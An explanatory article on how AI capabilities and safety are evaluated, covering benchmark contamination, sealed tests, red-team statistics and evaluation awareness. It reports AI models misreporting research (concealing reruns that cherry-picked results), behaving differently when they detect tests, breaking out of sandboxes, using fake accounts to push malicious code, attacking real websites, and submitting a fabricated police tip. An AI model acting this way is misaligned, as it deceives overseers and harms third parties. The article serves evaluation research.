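The larger problem is that models now pass these benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, and according to METR, models beat experts on most biology benchmarks. The benchmarks can therefore no longer rule out much about the strongest models, although they are still useful for weaker ones. Harder and more realistic benchmarks could restore some of this usefulness. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks. It uses raw experimental data because tests built on figures from published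 papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work.

SecureBio also proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. In clinical trials, such measures would be called validated surrogates. Researchers could start with the mistakes that held participants back, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, and write test questions about them. If newer models did better on those questions and their users also did better in a new trial, the questions could help assess later models without a full trial each time. Validating the questions this way would take several large trials with different models, and so far there has been one, with models from 2025.

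## Can a capability test be set before its answers exist?

Yes, but strictly speaking, only if its questions are about the future. In most of the tests described here, somebody already knew the answers but had not published them. Unpublished answers work just as well if the model can't get them any other way. The aim is to rule out contamination, since a model can repeat an answer from its training data without having the ability being tested.

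### How test questions get into training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways for test questions to get into the training data. Web scrapers may copy a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Datasets for later stages of training may contain similar material, and some developers include the questions on purpose to get a higher score. Restricting access to a benchmark helps only partly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that the questions can still reach a new model trained on the output of an older one that had seen them.

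Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, searched for any run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in one of 208 benchmarks, then removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports scores. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. In a collection of ten million documents, that rate would mean 2,600 matches, enough to hold every question in many benchmarks. The search also misses questions that someone has paraphrased or translated.

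*IronLLM* (2026) added a second search that compares meaning instead of wording. It counted a training example as contaminated only if the example tested the same thing as the benchmark question, and not if it was an independently written question on the same subject.

Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they look for signs in a model's behaviour that it has seen the test questions. It may recite test material, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, or score lower on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) looked for the second sign by comparing models' scores on GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a matching set written for the study. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set. Models that were more likely to generate the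 text of the old problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of them. But the best models of the time lost little or no accuracy, and even the worst affected could solve many of the new problems.

A more recent comparison uses the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. The exam's 2024 problems had become a standard AI benchmark. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on those problems with their scores on the 2025 problems, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 scores implied, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 points better.

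The smaller gaps are weak evidence by themselves. Each year has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gap is three problems, and a few problems that happened to suit language models would have raised many models' scores at once. A 40-point gap is much harder to explain that way. The gaps were also much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition whose old problems are less likely to be in training data.

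### Learning the subject or learning the exam

Training on similar problems isn't cheating in itself. Students practise on past papers too, and a model that can then solve new problems has learned something general. But its ability may be narrower than you'd expect from its score, because it may partly have learned how to handle a particular kind of exam. New questions in the same format can't reveal this, since the same technique works on them.

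Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model can sometimes find it by spotting a pattern or trying many possibilities, even if it can't prove the answer is right. When Balunovic and colleagues prompted earlier models for proofs, some put the whole proof in the box meant for a final answer or wrote as if the answer had to be a number. GPT-5 averaged 91% on four answer-only competitions from 2025 but scored 38% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which requires proofs. The IMO problems are also harder, so the format explains only part of the difference.

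### Protein structures that nobody has published

Every two years since 1994, participants in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) have predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or expect to soon, give the organisers the sequence and keep the structure private until the predictions are in. Some of the answers therefore don't exist yet when the organisers release the sequences.

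Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. The main score, GDT, is roughly the percentage of amino acids predicted in the right place, averaged over four distance limits, from strict to loose. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. This score could not have come from memorised answers. By the 2024 round, predictions for single proteins were mostly accurate, but those for RNA molecules were often still poor.

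Predictors can still get some information about the answers in advance. A laboratory may publish its structure too early, in which case the organisers drop the protein from the test. More often, public databases already contain the structure of a related protein. Using it is fair, because a biologist would do the same, but it makes the prediction much easier, so the assessors separately report results for proteins without known relatives. CASP also covers only proteins whose shapes a laboratory can determine, so its results are weaker evidence about other proteins.

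### Newly set competition problems

Mathematics competitions produce new problems every year, and their organisers try to make sure nobody has seen them before. MathArena, a project led by ETH Zurich, runs models on these problems within hours or days of each competition. Software checks numerical answers, and two human experts grade each proof without knowing which model wrote it.

This timing protects only the scores of models that already existed. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after all four competitions in its 91% average, and the two models ranked just below it also came out after the competitions. MathArena marks such scores on its leaderboard. A marked score doesn't show that the model had seen the problems, but it is weaker evidence than a score obtained on the day of the competition. New problems may also resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions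 of 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, mostly the easier ones.

Small competitions also give imprecise scores. Balunovic and colleagues report a margin of error of 2.4 points for GPT-5's average, calculated by treating its four answers to each problem as independent. If the model tends to get each problem either always right or always wrong, the margin could be up to twice as wide.

Sealed tests can also become too easy. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena had stopped maintaining all but one of its original benchmarks within about a year. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and 74% on questions drawn from new research papers. The research questions need a different safeguard because their answers are in public papers. MathArena therefore doesn't let models search the web, which makes the test less like real research.

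In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and the IMO's organisers graded the solutions (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). An investor also reported perfect scores for four other models, but ran the test privately and used AI agents based on Claude as graders (Jurnalul, *Premieră mondială*, 2026). The investor's results are weaker evidence, although many news reports gave both sets equal weight.

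LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming. It collects problems from contest websites, records when each one appeared, and checks models' code with hidden tests. Anyone can score a model on only the problems newer than its training data. In the original 2024 study, one DeepSeek model released shortly after August 2023 did much worse on LeetCode problems published after that month, which suggests that its training data included some of the older ones. By mid-2025, the best models solved about 80% of recent problems.

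Testing a model only on problems published after its training data ends requires knowing that end date, and developers don't always disclose it or account for later updates. Fewer of the collected problems are also usable with each new model, so a comparison of the newest models may rest on only a few months of problems.

### Questions about the future

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on forecasting events that have not happened yet. Every two weeks, the institute releases new questions, some taken from prediction markets and others generated from data that change regularly, such as share prices. Models submit probabilities before a deadline, and the institute calculates their Brier scores as the outcomes become known. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted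 score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

If a test asks about future events, its answers can't leak, but good forecasts of them can. A model that finds the current price on a prediction market can copy it and score well without doing any forecasting itself. These tests also tend to use questions that resolve quickly, so they provide less evidence about long-range forecasts.

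Because it can take months or years to learn the outcomes, researchers often backtest models by asking about past events and having the model answer as if it were still, say, early 2024. But the model may have learned what happened in training. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling it to ignore anything it learned later doesn't work, because models can't reliably separate knowledge from before and after the date. *The New Quant* (2025) warns that a model that appears to predict share returns may be recalling them.

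Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the outcome can leak through the choice of questions even when a model's training data end before the events. Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks a model to forecast, as of 2024, whether a country will pass a certain law before 2030, and keeps only questions that already have an answer. If the law has passed, the answer is yes. If it hasn't, nobody can know the answer until 2030, so the researcher drops the question. The answer to every remaining question of this type is yes, so a model that always says yes gets full marks. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test, such as whether the law will pass before 2026.

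Questions written from news reports have a subtler version of this problem. If a company shuts down in 2024, journalists write less about it in 2025, so a researcher who builds questions from 2025 articles will ask few about that company, though someone writing in 2024 might have asked many. The backtest then covers a different mix of questions than a forecaster would have faced at the time.

Search engines also leak information about an event, even when the researcher limits results to pages from before it. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which such a search returned an article about how the US Electoral College works. The article was written before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, but was relevant to the query only because of that attack, so the search engine's ranking reflected later events.

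### A training method the models had not seen

It is harder to test whether a model can invent a new method than whether it can solve a problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked models to match a recent human invention that was missing from their training data. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method published in January 2026 for training a language model on its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of processor time each, with no internet access.

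On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements that didn't come from the method itself. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own reports gave a much better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results, like a team that builds 20 equally good models and publishes the highest score. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left out its own reruns. Epoch discovered this only because its researchers checked the work, so a test that relied on the reports would have missed it.

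By the time Epoch finished its analysis, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the answer had stayed out of training data for less than a year. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the code it was given for the method's name. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. The contaminated test was still useful because Astra and Fable 5.1 fell short of the original result even though they knew about the method. A lack of ideas therefore can't fully explain such failures, and the models must also have had trouble carrying ideas out.

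This was one task, and the standard was high because researchers publish the ideas that work, and most ideas don't. Many human researchers with the same task and budget might also have achieved only a small part of SDPO's gain. The result shows that the models didn't match a successful human invention, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that better prevents models from having seen the answers. AI agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, which no model could have read, and the papers' human authors judged the results and rejected both. However, the judges had spent months on their own approach and may have been hard on a different one. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate.

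### Results that need no test

Sometimes what a model produces is enough to prove its ability. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, which can't have memorised it because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so checking those steps doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was really the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumed nothing extra. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

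One genuine success would be enough to show that an expert working with Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a randomised trial would add nothing.

A laboratory experiment can check a new protein as Lean checks a proof. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier model, OpenAI explains that tests run only on a computer are often of limited value because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. In November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had helped to design. About 11% of the proteins bound to their targets. If every design had an 11% chance, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89^20). Some targets are harder than others, so the chance would vary.

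Specialised biology models supplied some of the sequences and helped choose which designs to test, so GPT-6 didn't achieve the 11% alone. Binding is also a surrogate endpoint, and a protein can bind to its target without being useful as a medicine.

### What a success leaves unknown

Companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely list the failures. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to AI research have the same bias, which makes them hard to generalise from. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each open problem and a company tries 500, the company can expect about five real solutions, but a mathematician who brought the model a new problem would still have only a 1% chance of getting it solved.

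In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem (Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*). If it tried all 500, its success rate was 18%, which is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

It can also be unclear how much of the work people did. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, by Alpöge's account, Claude got far ahead near the end. The proof doesn't show whether Claude could have found it alone or with a less expert partner. That uncertainty matters more than whether the proof is correct to someone who wants to know if amateurs could now do such mathematics.

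An earlier result shows why comparisons with older models are useful. When an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, many people took it as a sign that the new model was much more capable. But a mathematician later got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. The older model may have had the ability all along. But the mathematician already knew that the conjecture was false, while most earlier attempts had not assumed this, and knowing whether to prove or disprove a conjecture can make the problem much easier. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to give both models the same set of unsolved problems, with the same budget and no hints.

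Success on a famous problem is also a poor guide to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These are the company's estimates for its own staff's work, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

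## What can safety tests before release show about behaviour after release?

Safety tests can show that a model rarely fails in the situations they cover. They provide much less evidence about failures that happen once in 100,000 uses, or in situations that nobody thought to test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. A developer runs n tests that are independent of one another and resemble real use. The probability that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

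(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, the test results are consistent with as many as 300,000 failures. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show whether it is.

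If a model fails one of n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Fixing the fault and passing the same tests again doesn't lower the bound, because the developer has now adjusted the model to those tests. Getting back to 3/n requires passing n new tests.

### How many prompts a clean result needs

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. The table's middle column uses the size of AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests.

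| True rate of harmful output | Chance that 520 prompts reveal none | Clean prompts needed to exclude that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur looked at eight widely used test sets, each with 250 to 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to exclude a rate of 1 in 100, but none can exclude 1 in 1,000.

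Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the last one, and showing this takes even more data. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful output from 1% to 0.5%. With the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

Kaur doesn't conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. A clean run on 520 prompts cuts the odds that a model's rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of 14, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter.

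Skilled testers can learn more from one attempt than from one benchmark prompt. Suppose a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But the team has to know its own success rate, which means trying its methods on a model already known to be unsafe. Developers almost never report this rate. Testers can also easily overcount their trials, because a hundred messages that each build on the last reply count as only one trial.

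Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts. That limit seems too low now that software can write prompts and grade the answers, but more prompts help only if they are reasonably independent and resemble real use.

### Why the assumptions usually fail

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will usually handle the rest. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. If the model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2%, rather than the 0.6% that 520 independent prompts would give.

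Unrepresentative prompts are a bigger problem, because no formula corrects for them. Suppose a model fails whenever a conversation has some unusual feature, which appears in one real conversation in 1,000 but in none of the test prompts. The model will pass any number of these tests and then fail about a million times in a billion conversations.

Kaur compared two red-team benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is unsurprising because most users aren't trying to provoke harmful output. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

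Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth, so tests with a single message miss attacks that escalate gradually. The company also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. They are a poor surrogate endpoint because a model that refused every conversation about suicide would get a perfect score and give no help to anyone in crisis.

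### Driverless cars

The best evidence on safety in use comes from driverless cars, because companies can count miles and crashes and compare them with human driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

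Injuries are much more common than deaths, so companies can compare injury rates after far fewer miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has found in its own analyses that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The comparison isn't randomised, though, and it depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers to the places where its cars operate.

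An average can also hide a problem in one setting. A driverless car might do well on city streets but mishandle construction zones on a freeway. If it drove into a closed lane and nobody was hurt, the mistake wouldn't count as an injury crash.

Driverless cars could have a lower average injury rate than human drivers even if their rate were higher in one setting. In an invented example, freeways make up 5% of the miles, and human drivers crash equally often on all roads. Driverless cars crash twice as often as human drivers on freeways but 90% less often on other roads. Overall, they would still have about 80% fewer crashes, but a passenger about to take the freeway would want to know the freeway figure.

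General-purpose language models are used in many more settings than cars are, and for most of those settings nobody knows how often a person would make the same mistake as the model.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, adds another difference between testing and use. This is an unusual kind of dataset shift because the model can detect it and change its behaviour in response. More tests then give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves otherwise.

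Suppose a model never misbehaves on tasks it identifies as tests and misbehaves on 1% of all other tasks. If it identifies 96% of tests correctly and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 0.04% of tests and 0.95% of real tasks. The tests would understate the rate of misbehaviour on real tasks by a factor of about 24, and running more of them would not correct this.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November 2026. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often the model was sure it was being tested, or how often it acted differently because it suspected a test.

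Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour from Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations to be low. Part of the evidence came from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But its outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Anthropic says this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

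The improvement could therefore come from better training, better detection of tests by the model, or both. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but hardly estimates its effect. In Anthropic's audits, researchers look inside the model for signs that it treats the situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

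Together with the sandbox results, these figures suggest that awareness isn't the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, but Opus 5.5 broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios, about a sixth of the rate for Mythos 5.1. Something else must differ between them, unless the audits are a poor guide to how aware the models were in the sandbox. They may be, because they used different scenarios and may miss some awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

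After Mythos 5 behaved badly in an AISI test, both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether the improvement came from training or from the models' awareness of the test.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look less safe than it is, although the more common worry is that it makes a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real tasks, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in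 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

Hsu and Arnesen think the models' behaviour depended on what they guessed the test was for. Models that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Models that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading respected it only 22.8% of the time, and they would have had a reason to ignore a warning. The pairs of test and real tasks matched only roughly, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than the test result.

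### Forecasts that can be checked

A prediction of how a model will behave in use is more valuable if someone can later check it. One way to make such a prediction is to extrapolate from ordinary tests.

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, so it treats a prompt that almost caused a failure the same as one that came nowhere near. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output, even if it is one in a billion. For a specific output, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises in a regular way as the set grows, so they could fit a curve to a small set and extend it to larger ones.

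In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−10 of producing the harmful output. The most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a probability of 10^−6.4. The exponent shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in prompts. If this continues, the most dangerous of a million prompts will have a probability of about 10^−4.1, or 1 in 12,500. Running each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no harmful output, but the forecast implies that one of a million users may find a prompt that produces it if they try it often enough.

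Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on sets of prompts up to 1,000 times as large as those they had fitted the curve to, and found that they could predict the emergence of several kinds of harmful behaviour. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same mix as the earlier ones. Attackers who learn from each other's successes, or a new kind of user, would break that assumption.

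Developers can get a more realistic mix of prompts by reusing anonymised conversations that people had with an older model. They remove the older model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Graders then count how often the new replies have a given fault. OpenAI calls these tests production evaluations. Real prompts contain fewer signs of a test, and the developer can compare the predicted rate of the fault with the rate after release.

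For example, if the new model shows a fault in 10 of 100,000 replayed conversations, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 18 per 100,000. If graders then find 30 cases in a random sample of 100,000 conversations after release, the forecast was too low, and the developer can look for the reason. A score on a set of artificial attacks doesn't predict a rate that the developer could check this way.

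Replay is also limited because everything before the last reply reflects the older model, and users might have written different things to the new one. Replaying an agent's work is harder. If the new model runs a command that the old one didn't, the records don't contain the result, so the developer has to simulate it. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in simulated results can reveal the test even when the conversation is real. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has the same difficulty with test scenarios that it bases on internal transcripts and runs on realistic infrastructure.

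OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for faults in its models. The faults they found include using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked the model's progress and fabricating records without telling the user, according to Infobae. These audits are good at showing that a fault exists, but they don't show how often it occurs in real work, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes. What they find also depends on the auditors' access and resources.

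### What models did on real websites

Some failures came to light only because models had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, or got around restrictions on data and on its own tools. The cases came from Anthropic's own tests and staff, not from customers, but the websites were real, and US federal, state or local government agencies ran some of them.

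Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which an unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A simulated website that always loads and asks for confirmation would not have revealed either mistake.

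In the best-known case, Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. The model wrote as someone who recalled seeing a person matching the description near the scene, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

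Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the police heard about it in the week of the October report and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents similar accidents but also removes the conditions that revealed these faults.

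Earlier incidents were more serious, and some took longer to come to light. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, even though their instructions said they had no access. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The oldest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't disclose it until September.

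The overall rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, means very little. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The rate must have been far higher among runs with that error. Failures that share a cause like this are not independent, so the rule of three wouldn't apply to them either.

In the January case, believing that everything was part of a test seems to have made the model's behaviour worse. Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its intended target, tried eight times to abandon the task and then attacked a stranger's computer. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* reports that only 1% of the model's reasoning steps considered that the computer might belong to an unrelated party.

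The AISI test of Mythos 5 had a similar problem, except that the testers had enabled internet access on purpose. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A few dozen tests were enough to find this failure because it occurred in 21% of runs. By the rule of three, 43 clean runs would still have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

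Monitoring after release can catch what earlier tests missed, but only if someone recognises the failure in the records. Developers often use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

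## Can trials keep pace with models that change every few months?

Trials can keep up with some updates to a narrow tool, such as a program that flags high-risk patients, because researchers can reuse much of an earlier trial. Keeping up with general-purpose models is much harder. Newer models have usually replaced the one tested by the time a large trial is published.

### How far trials lag behind

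Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to co-author Luca Righetti's post for METR. AI companies launched four frontier models while it ran, and they typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to new models as they came out, but GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The results, published six months later, therefore mostly reflect models from the first half of 2025.

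Cost may be a smaller obstacle to trials than it seems, because benchmarks can be expensive too. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and gives a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. But Righetti points out that most benchmarks have a short useful life because models beat them within months. Righetti thinks the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them.

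Medical trials also lag. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 papers, of which only 84 were randomised trials. The median time from a model's release to the paper's publication was 21 months for trials that named a model, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag more to the choice of model than to the length of trials. They found that 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family, and that trials of families still in development lagged no further behind than other studies.

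That comparison is weak evidence, because it includes only 22 trials and appears to date each model family by its latest release. A trial that used the first GPT-4 could therefore count as up to date. Some teams may also have started with a current model that its developer discontinued before the trial ended. Half of the trials didn't specify the version they tested, which makes it hard to judge whether their results apply to later versions.

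### Reusing an earlier trial

A new version of a model often gives the same output as the old one for a given patient, and an earlier trial may already show what happens to such patients. Suppose a trial randomly assigned hospitals to use either a model that flags high-risk patients or no model. Researchers then run a new version on the records of 1,000 typical patients, and it agrees with the old one on 800 of them.

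| Old model | New model | Patients | What the old trial shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 200 | Outcomes with a flag |
| No flag | No flag | 600 | Outcomes without a flag |
| Flag | No flag | 100 | Outcomes without a flag, from hospitals with no model |
| No flag | Flag | 100 | Nothing about outcomes with a flag |

Researchers need to enrol only new patients like the last 100. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, calculate what researchers can conclude without enrolling anyone. Suppose researchers infer from the old data that 810 of the other 900 patients would survive with the new model. The last 100 could all die or all survive, so overall survival would be between 81% and 91%. If 88% survived in hospitals with no model, the researchers can't tell whether the new model helps.

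They could narrow the range by assuming that a flag never harms a patient. If 80 of the last 100 would survive without a flag, the lower limit rises to 89%, and the new model looks better than no model. (These figures ignore sampling error.)

The calculation also depends on how much doctors trust each model, because they may ignore a flag from one that raises many false alarms. Chen and Oberst assume that the same flag is at least as helpful when it comes from a more accurate model. They also assume that doctors treat unflagged patients as they would without a model, which would be wrong if doctors found the lack of a flag reassuring. Researchers can check both assumptions by including two models of different accuracy in the original trial and comparing outcomes among patients for whom the models gave the same output. If these patients did worse with the more accurate model, the first assumption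 would be false.

Choosing the more accurate new version isn't a safe alternative to a trial. In a simulation by Chen and Oberst, one model was correct for 62.5% of patients and another for 47.5%, but 48% of patients survived with the first and 71% with the second. The first model flagged many obvious cases, in which an alert did little.

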